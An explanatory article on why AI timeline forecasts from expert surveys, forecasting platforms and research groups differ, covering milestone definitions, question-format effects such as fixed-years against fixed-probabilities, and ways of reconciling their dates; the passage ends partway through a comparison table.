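# Reconciling AI timeline estimates from sources that ask different questions

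## Why forecasts of AI milestones are hard to compare

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, called a milestone. A milestone can be fairly narrow, such as writing software without human help, or very broad, such as doing every job that people do. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about timelines since at least 2009, and forecasting websites, betting markets and small research groups now publish their own dates. The milestone that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of work, but it has no standard definition and each publisher of forecasts writes its own. Reconciling the forecasts means working out how much of the gap between two dates comes from differences in the questions and how much from differences in the forecasters' beliefs.

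Forecasts for different milestones can be decades apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which 2,778 AI researchers took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. HLMI is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while FAOL is the point at which somebody could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

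Other sources give dates for different milestones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the median in late October 2026 was November 2030 for a "general AI" and September 2027 for a "weakly general AI". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder". In the group's newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027.

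| Source | Collected | Who answered | How many | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | 5–24 October 2023 | Researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues | 1,714 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | 5–24 October 2023 | The same pool | 774 | FAOL | 2116 |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | 20 April–11 May 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | 264 or more, superforecasters included | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, supposing this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
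| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | Registered users | About 1,900 | First "general AI" | November 2030 |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | Registered users | About 1,800 | First "weakly general AI" | September 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2 April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | 1 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
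| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | The update's authors | 6 | An AI company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, supposing no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

The ESPAI rows are three years old, and no newer results had replaced them by early 2026. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, said results from a fourth round in 2024 were "coming soon". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey.

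Differences in difficulty between the milestones explain less of the variation in dates than one might expect. HLMI covers every task, which on a plain reading includes physical ones. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work and is allowed to cost up to five times as much as human labor. LEAP's panelists gave a date three years further out than the HLMI date, even though their milestone looks easier and they answered two and a half years later, after a lot of AI progress. Metaculus's "general AI" includes robotics, yet its date is almost twenty years before LEAP's.

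### Where the numbers come from

Each of ESPAI's four rounds drew a fresh sample. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers and randomly assigned those who replied to different questions. The respondents who forecast HLMI and those who forecast FAOL were therefore random samples of the same pool, so differences in the kinds of people answering each question cannot account for the 69-year gap between the two answers.

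Each survey respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves to get 2047, the year at which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls, so the same answers could yield a somewhat different year.

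LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can show whether people have changed their minds. When a survey uses a new sample, its date may change because different people replied. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters (people with high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) gave in LEAP's first wave with their answers in the eighth, nine months later. Their views changed slightly. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The AGI question was not repeated, so LEAP's 2050 estimate cannot yet be tracked in this way. That estimate is also a different statistic from ESPAI's 2047, because the Institute reports medians across its panelists, while ESPAI averages whole probability curves.

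Metaculus is a forecasting platform where users make predictions without betting money. They assign probabilities to possible dates and can revise them at any time, and the site combines their entries into a running community forecast. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether the event has happened.

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if a milestone arrives by a stated date. If a contract that would pay one dollar trades at 30 cents, people usually read that as a probability of about 30%. The table has no row for prediction markets because it lists years, and a market price gives the probability for a year that has already been chosen.

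At the AI Futures Project, a few named people build a mathematical model, enter their own estimates, and then adjust the output by judgment. The resulting forecasts are closer to an individual's considered opinion than to a poll or the raw result of a calculation. In August 2026, for instance, the model using Brendan Halstead's estimates gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project explained at the time that Halstead thought this overconfident and published 60% and 80% instead.

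### Curves, quantiles and two ways of asking

All of these sources describe a probability distribution over dates, but most give only one point on it. For example, an invented forecaster, Maya, holds the following views about a milestone.

| By the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's probability that the milestone has arrived | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% |

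This is a timeline curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. It shows, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. It never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. Maya's curve stops at 80% because she thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone won't arrive this century.

One can read the curve in two directions. A fixed-years question asks for the probability that the milestone is reached by a given year. Asked about 2035, Maya answers 30%. A fixed-probabilities question asks for the year by which the milestone has a given probability of being reached. Asked about 50%, she answers 2040. A year given in answer to this second kind of question is called a quantile, and the 50% quantile is the median. A newspaper could truthfully report either that Maya thinks the milestone is unlikely by 2035 or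 that she expects it in 2040, and the two reports would seem to describe different forecasters.

LEAP asked in a third way, for the median year of arrival if the milestone arrives before 2100. Maya's answer is now the year when her curve reaches 40%, half of the 80% chance she gives to arrival before 2100. That year is around 2037, about three years earlier than her ordinary median, though her opinion hasn't changed. LEAP's median expert also put 80% on AGI before 2100, so the panel's 2050 is earlier than an ordinary median would be.

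Forecasts of the same milestone can depend on how the question is asked. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents who were asked when HLMI would reach fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were asked how likely it was by fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did not know which version was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to produce the headline date of 2047.

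The gap between two probability curves also depends on where it is measured. HLMI and FAOL are ten years apart at the 10% point (2027 and 2037) but 69 years apart at the median. So "researchers expect FAOL seven decades after HLMI" is true at the median and badly wrong at the 10% point. Comparing whole curves sometimes makes a gap look larger. Metaculus's users put the middle half of their probability for "general AI" between March 2028 and October 2036, which doesn't overlap with LEAP's middle half, from 2039 to 2065.

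### What can open a gap between two forecasts

There are seven things to check when published forecasts give different dates: the milestone, the resolution criteria, the answer format, the horizon, the date of collection, the population of forecasters, and real disagreement. Real disagreement means that people with the same event in mind and the same information expect it at different times. The other six can make the dates differ even if the forecasters would not dispute each other's beliefs.

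The obvious difference between forecasts is the milestone they predict. Metaculus's two questions have medians three years apart, but the forecasts are consistent because "weakly general AI" is the lower bar. A source can also change its milestone between updates, which is easy to miss. The AI Futures Project's headline forecast was mid-2028 for an automated coder in April and 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher in November. The second milestone is more demanding, so the gap of about a year between the dates doesn't show how much the forecast changed. A like-for-like comparison would start with Kokotajlo's August forecast, which gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

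Resolution criteria matter because somebody has to decide that the event has happened. For LEAP, AGI exists when more than half of the panelists agree that it does, so panelists have to forecast both the technology and each other's willingness to call it AGI. ESPAI's questions will never formally resolve. In the listing of 26 October 2026, the middle half of the community forecast for Metaculus's "weakly general AI" began on 23 September 2026, so about a quarter of the probability was on dates already past, even though the question was still open. Perhaps some users had not updated old forecasts, or perhaps some thought that a system had already met the criteria but nobody had yet ruled on it.

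Besides the answer format, discussed above with ESPAI's 17 and 34 years, questions differ in their horizon, the stretch of future they cover. LEAP's stops at 2100, so a panelist who agreed with ESPAI's 2116 for some milestone could not give that year as an answer. ESPAI has a similar problem. Its fixed-years questions usually went no further than 50 years ahead, and 2116 was 93 years ahead, so for the half of respondents who got those questions, the fitted curve extends well beyond the years they were considering.

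Forecasts are also hard to compare when they were made at different times. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives Metaculus's median for "general AI" as 2033 in February 2026, two years later than it had been a year before. By October 2026 the median was November 2030. The gap between Metaculus and another source could therefore differ by more than two years depending on the month in which someone compared them. Subtracting a standard amount from old forecasts doesn't solve this, because forecasts for different milestones shift by different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier and the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved one year earlier on average.

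The effect of who is forecasting is harder to separate from real disagreement, since different groups do hold different views. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about a 28% chance of it by 2030. Both used Metaculus's definition. Some of that gap comes from when the forecasts were made, because ChatGPT came out in between and Samotsvety's own forecasts had moved considerably earlier since 2022. But 80,000 Hours also thinks that Samotsvety's members and Metaculus's users were already unusually interested in AI. When groups differ in this way, the gap between their medians partly reflects who was recruited, since moving some enthusiasts from one group to the other would shift both medians without anyone changing their mind.

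The differences that remain are real disagreement, and there are plenty of them. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timelines. Even the clearest example of disagreement in the table's sources, the April update from Kokotajlo and colleagues, may partly reflect a difference in the question. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland share a model, a definition and a publication date, but their medians for the automated coder were mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing things down, and that some of its authors had been assuming that nothing would. Some of the two-year gap may therefore exist because Kokotajlo and Lifland were answering different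 questions.

Goodheart Labs runs a web dashboard that shows AGI forecasts from different sources side by side, without converting them to a common milestone or format. This is useful for following each forecast over time. The question behind each line stays the same, so when the line moves, its forecasters have changed their minds or the crowd has changed. If every line moves earlier in the same month, something has probably happened that many kinds of forecasters noticed. The gap between two lines is harder to interpret because their questions differ. Many of the same users have presumably answered both of Metaculus's questions, even though the two forecasts look on a chart like the views of rival groups three years apart. The midpoint between them, April 2029, isn't a forecast for either milestone.

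## How question wording changes experts' answers

When two sources give different dates, readers usually can't tell how much of the gap comes from wording, because the sources also differ in who answered and when. AI Impacts avoids this problem in ESPAI by randomly assigning respondents to different questions. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations. Separately, half of the respondents were asked for years and half for probabilities. In 2023, each of these differences in the question changed the expected wait by a factor of two or more.

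### Tasks and occupations

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL both included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. In its questionnaire for the previous round, AI Impacts (2022) then asked some respondents "In how many years do you expect full automation of labor", with blanks for a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%).

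On a literal reading, FAOL can't come after HLMI. If machines can do every task, and a job is made up of tasks, then machines can do every job. FAOL also looks slightly easier, since it only requires that somebody *could* build the machines. A forecaster whose estimates obey the laws of probability would therefore give FAOL at least as high a chance as HLMI of arriving by any given year. As a group, respondents gave FAOL a lower chance in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare.

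| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years | 259 / 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years | 461 / 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714 / 774 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was smaller in years in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, but larger relative to the expected wait. Respondents put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and 3.9 times as far away in 2023.

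The choice of measure matters even more for small probabilities. Among people who gave probabilities in 2016, AI Impacts found that the answers for twenty years out were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations, a factor of a thousand. In 2023 the median answers to those questions were 30% and 2%, a factor of only 15, but the gap in percentage points had grown from 10 to 28. The factor of a thousand mostly reflects how close to zero a number people chose to mean "almost certainly not".

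Articles that report a date from the 2023 survey usually give readers only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### What could explain the gap between tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. The two sets of questions differed in a couple of ways besides their definitions, and the survey's data are relevant to some of the possible explanations.

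One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who worried about a war or a collapse in research funding might reasonably give a later date for FAOL. According to Adamczewski, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 18% within ten years and 35% within twenty, compared with 6% and 12% for FAOL. If the two milestones are really the same event and a disruption would prevent it altogether, respondents would need to believe in a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within ten years to lower 18% to 6%. Few AI researchers are likely to have thought so in 2023, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

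People may also picture physical work when they read "occupations" but forget about it when they read "tasks". Grace and colleagues mention this possibility in their preprint, based on their experience of testing the questions. The survey has some evidence against it as the main cause. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. This suggests that people who thought FAOL was a long way off weren't thinking mainly about physical work.

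The same testing suggested that some people read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. This is plausible, since replacing every worker would take much longer than building machines that could replace them, but the published answers provide no test of it.

The most interesting difference is that only the FAOL group forecast the automation of particular occupations first. These respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become fully automatable. They then named the occupation they expected to be last and estimated its date, before forecasting FAOL. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them notice difficulties they would otherwise have overlooked.

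Answers from the first round fit this idea. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks them down by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and the job of AI researcher to become automatable in 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124. Both groups put this one job decades later than every task in the economy, and they did so before reaching the FAOL question, so the wording of the FAOL definition can't have caused the gap.

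Something similar happened with tasks alone. In 2023 one random group of respondents forecast when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and their combined answer was 27 years. The combined answer for HLMI, which covers every task, was 24 years. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but coherent forecasts would put "every task" at or after the hardest single task on the list, and here it came before. This inconsistency doesn't involve occupations, and it suggests that people don't think of the hardest cases when they forecast everything at once.

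Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, describes how this might work. In their theory people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. The probability someone gives to A as against B is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Spelling out the different ways in which B could happen tends to raise s(B), although B is still the same event. Suppose a respondent feels support of 3 for "machines will be able to do everything by 2043" and 7 for "they won't". The answer is 3/10, or 30%. Now the respondent spends a few minutes thinking about surgeons, AI researchers and the last job to go. "They won't" has become a list of specific ways to fall short, its support rises to, say, 27, and the answer falls to 3/30, or 10%.

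Everyone who forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) had gone through the list of jobs first, so the survey can't separate the effect of the word "occupations" from the effect of the list. Separating them would take four groups, one for each question, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or FAOL, with and without specific examples beforehand. If HLMI forecasts were much later after a list of hard tasks, the examples would be the main cause of the gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

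The dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) are not necessarily the distorted ones, because respondents who have considered specific jobs may have thought harder. However, a third estimate from the survey favors the earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then projected when each area would reach human level if progress continued at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence, because the median marks when half of the areas would reach human level, which is a much lower bar than machines doing every task.

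### Years or probabilities

The other experiment compared the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years formats. Each person kept the same format for the whole survey. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format, giving the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Another 837 answered in the fixed-years format, giving the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last date was 50 years away. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, which AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

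Adamczewski published the raw answers, before any curve fitting. These are the medians.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Some respondents were asked when HLMI would reach a given probability, and others were asked how probable it would be after a fixed number of years. In the first group, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The median time to a 10% chance was 5 years in the first group and 10 in the fixed-years group. The fixed-years format therefore doubled the wait at both points, the same ratio as between the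 17 and 34 years that Grace and colleagues got from averaged curves.

Changing the milestone affected answers more than changing the question format. Among people who named years, the 50% point was 20 years away for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 70 years away for full automation of labor (FAOL). For FAOL, the format seems to matter less at low probabilities, as the median reached 10% at 40 years in one format and 50 years in the other.

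The format also matters for nearer milestones. Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random. In the fixed-years group, half gave at least a 50% chance that retail sales would be fully automatable by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% put the 50% point at 2043 or sooner. A typical view in the first group was therefore among the most cautious in the second.

The effect has appeared in every round, though its size varies. Grace and colleagues estimated it in the 2016 data by regressing the logarithm of each person's median wait on question format, adjusting for factors such as region and seniority. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34, which corresponds to waits about 29% shorter, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

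A separate survey in 2019 found a larger effect. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted 2,652 authors from two leading machine learning conferences and got usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence from 289. Two of the team had worked on the 2016 survey, but the team used a new, lower bar, defined as machines that collectively outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities format gave waits 57% shorter than those given the other format. In the regression that included both features of the survey and personal characteristics, such as where respondents had studied, the format was the only significant predictor.

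### Why the format might matter

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. Someone who sees "10 years", "20 years" and "40 years" may take them as a hint about the sensible range. The median HLMI respondent reached 50% exactly at the last date offered. But respondents clearly weren't just filling in a standard set of rising numbers, because at the last date they gave only 10% for FAOL and 90% for retail sales. Offering different dates to different random groups would show how much the dates matter. The mistaken use of 40 years would have provided this test if another random group of HLMI respondents in the survey had been given 50 years.

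Another candidate is insensitivity to the length of the horizon. Comerford and Soll (2025) propose that people often answer a question about a trend by answering an easier one, such as whether things are good or bad now. Likewise, "how likely is this within 20 years?" might turn into "how close does this feel?", which has the same answer for 20 years as for 40. One of ESPAI's questions on extinction suggests that this does happen. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 respondents how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and asked another 655 how likely this was within the next 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups, and the averages were 16.2% and 14.4%. (Perhaps they thought nearly all the danger lay in this century, in which case the similar answers would be reasonable.)

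Insensitivity doesn't fit the HLMI answers very well. It should make people's probabilities too flat, so the fixed-years group would give higher probabilities than the other group at short horizons and lower ones at long horizons. But the fixed-years group gave lower probabilities throughout. Its median at ten years was 10%, while linear interpolation between the other group's medians gives about 23%. At forty years the figures are 50% and about 77%. The fixed-years answers also rise faster than they would with a constant 10% chance per decade, which would give only 34% after forty years. Seeing the three dates together presumably reminds people to distinguish between them.

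Support theory suggests a third cause. "In how many years do you expect this?" directs attention to the milestone arriving, so respondents can easily forget that it may never arrive. "How likely is this by 2043?" makes it natural to consider failure. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group could write "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years, but very few did. Their average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years, which is what four such answers among 875 would produce. When respondents were asked for probabilities instead, at least 15% gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years. Among those asked to name a year for a 10% chance, about 85% named one within 20 years.

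This explanation seems to fit best of the three, but it is a guess made after seeing the data. Someone can consistently believe in a 10% chance by 2063 and a 90% chance by 2500. An experiment could test it by first asking everyone whether the milestone will ever happen, then checking whether the answers to the two formats are closer together.

### Which format gives better answers

In 2016 Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate. They also noted that earlier surveys on human-level AI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had tended to use fixed years. Older AI surveys may therefore have given earlier dates than ESPAI's combined date simply because of their format. When AI Impacts compared its 2016 results with an older survey, it used only the fixed-probabilities answers, whose median was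 2057, instead of the combined date of 2061.

A 2008 experiment by Ali Abbas and colleagues, published in *Decision Analysis*, compared the two approaches outside AI. Fixing the values and asking for probabilities had a slight but consistent advantage, including in accuracy and in how reliably people's probabilities rose when they should. ESPAI's fixed-years questions use this format. If the result carries over, the later dates those questions produce deserve a bit more than half the weight, but a slight advantage in a laboratory is weak evidence for choosing between 17 years and 34.

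Both formats also confuse people. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found 196 participants (7%) who gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible for a milestone that stays reached. Seven of them gave fixed-years answers that added up to 100%, apparently because they were dividing the probability among the dates. Others typed a calendar year such as 2033 where the form required a number of years. The researchers repaired or removed these answers, but milder versions of the same confusion would not be detectable in the data.

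Economists have a similar problem with surveys of expected inflation. Pavlova (2024) lists wording, question order and the way a survey is administered as possible reasons answers differ. The Michigan Survey of Consumers has asked for a single expected figure since 1978, and in the 2010s the Federal Reserve Bank of New York introduced a survey that asks people to assign probabilities to ranges of inflation. Inflation is easier to study in one respect, because the true figure comes out soon afterwards and researchers can see which question drew more accurate answers.

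ESPAI's data could also support this kind of check. AI Impacts asked about dozens of narrow tasks in both formats, and respondents expected AI to manage most of them within ten years. Comparing the answers in each format with the dates when AI managed the tasks would show which format was more accurate over short horizons. That format might not be the better one for forecasting HLMI, since people may make different mistakes over 5 years than over 40.

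### Percentages, odds and small changes of wording

The most extreme wording effect in this area is in estimates of extinction risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely human extinction was by 2100 (*Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing example odds for rare events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues report a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude.

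The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it doesn't show which one mattered, and either could have. On a percentage scale, 1% already feels like a very small answer, and hardly anyone would think of typing 0.0000067%. The examples show people what a really small probability looks like, but they may also lead people to assume that extinction is similarly unlikely.

The answer format probably has little effect on probabilities near the middle of the scale. It could matter for the low ends of timeline curves, such as the median answers of 0% and 2% for FAOL within 10 and 20 years. There, the difference between "2%" and "1 in 10,000" may reflect the format more than the forecaster's beliefs. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' quantitative training might protect them from this effect to some degree. They also note that respondents who had thought more about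 AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity with small probabilities always pushed answers down.

A gentler test within ESPAI produced another incoherent result. AI Impacts asked 1,321 people how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked a different 661 about the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader event, and its average was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. Given the spread of answers, the gap between the averages is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, as support theory would predict.

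Some changes in wording have little effect on answers. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how much society should prioritize AI safety research, half of the respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The difference between the groups' answers was negligible (p = 0.56). Forecasts can therefore still be comparable when their questions are worded differently. The changes that had large effects altered what respondents had to imagine or what kind of number they had to give.

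LEAP's standing panel would be a good place for more experiments. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, has said that LEAP includes tests of framing and of the conditions in which people answer, but no results from its wording tests seem to have come out yet. Murphy also thinks the "1 in X" result is mainly about the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities and shouldn't be treated as typical of wording effects in general. That seems right for the size of the effect.

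### Whether the experts have a definite opinion

If the same group of experts expects HLMI in 17 years or 34 depending on the form they fill in, they may not have a definite expectation of when it will arrive. Adamczewski raises the possibility that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable", and that it is misleading even to call the spread of answers disagreement. On this view, respondents make up their answers on the spot, influenced by the question, rather than reporting a timeline they already had in mind.

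The survey provides some evidence for this. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive. Most respondents are experts on some other part of AI and may never have tried to make a numerical estimate of HLMI's timing before a survey asked for one.

The alternative view is that researchers do have opinions, but surveys measure them badly. Purely invented opinions would not be this consistent. In every round, respondents have put FAOL after HLMI, and those who studied in Asia have expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for both milestones moved earlier. Even the fixed-years group's 34 years for HLMI was shorter than the previous year's combined 37. Researchers evidently noticed that AI had improved, and the change was visible in the survey despite its noise. Their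 opinions seem definite enough to show the order of the milestones and whether the expected dates are moving, but too vague to show whether HLMI is two decades away or four.

An expert's answer can be thought of as their opinion, plus a shift due to the question's wording, plus a random error. Averaging 837 answers to the same question removes nearly all of the random error, which is why a large group's average can be accurate even when individual guesses are poor. But it removes none of the shift, because everyone in the group has the same one. Mixing two formats equally removes the shifts only if they are the same size in opposite directions. Nobody knows whether they are, since one format may be nearly right and the other badly off, or both may be off in the same direction. This is why Grace and colleagues concede that large framing effects count against the accuracy of even the combined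 answers.

Adamczewski favors combining them anyway, and would go further than AI Impacts by merging HLMI and FAOL into one result. He thinks the separate answers should also be available, but that a survey has to be summarized to be useful. He also has a good reply to anyone who accepts ESPAI's usual dates but objects in principle to combining answers to differently worded questions: 2047 is already an average over two formats whose answers differ by a factor of two.

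## What each milestone definition requires

The wording experiments in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) compared questions about nearly the same event, but forecasts from different publishers usually concern different events. To tell whether a forecast of 2047 disagrees with a forecast of 2050, readers need to know what would have to be true in each year.

### The definitions

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than "human workers", but ESPAI's definition doesn't specify which workers. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether machines that beat the average electrician but not the best one would count.

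Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires every occupation to meet the same standard, but the machines don't need to have been built yet. For the survey's narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. For HLMI and FAOL, their only guidance was "Think feasibility, not adoption", which doesn't specify how much engineering can remain unfinished.

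The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a more detailed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for its expert panel, LEAP. AGI has to be a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that falls short in even one of these occupations doesn't qualify. AGI can cost up to five times as much as human labor. If a person charges $50 for an hour of accounting, LEAP's AGI could cost up to $250 for the same work, while HLMI would have to cost less than $50. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so it doesn't rise if professionals improve by using AI.

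In a footnote to its post, the Institute defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the very best and has no cost ceiling. The Institute doesn't explain the difference, but it ties the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 to the longer definition, so that is the better one to use. The milestone is still a little uncertain, which matters when comparing LEAP's date with another source's.

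Metaculus uses a list of tests instead of a description of work. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves part of the "general AI" page as it stood in March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a play-money market that copies the Metaculus question, has the full list. One system must be able to do all of the following:

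- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person using text, images and audio
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions covering many academic and professional subjects
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

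The system has to be "unified", so developers can't combine four specialized programs. Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% on every subject in the question set. The March 2026 page requires only the 90% average, so Metaculus seems to have made the test slightly easier at some point while keeping the same title and running forecast.

The lower bar comes from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), another Metaculus question. A typical college-educated person could easily pass its tests, which include an easier Turing test, a score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, so a model trained on hundreds of them would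 fail even if it answered every question correctly.

Kokotajlo and colleagues count an AI as an automated coder if an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, so the AI doesn't have to be better than the engineers at everything. Suppose the engineers without AI would produce 100 units of useful software a month, and the AI without the engineers would produce 110. The company would keep the AI, even if people were still much better at tracking down the strangest bugs. It would also still have its researchers and managers to tell the AI what to build.

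| Milestone | Work covered | Physical work | Human standard | Cost limit | What must exist | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Yes, on a plain reading | "Human workers", level not given | Cheaper than people | Nothing on the market; it must be feasible | Many allowed |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Yes, on a plain reading | "Human workers", level not given | Cheaper than people | Nothing yet; somebody could build it | Many allowed |
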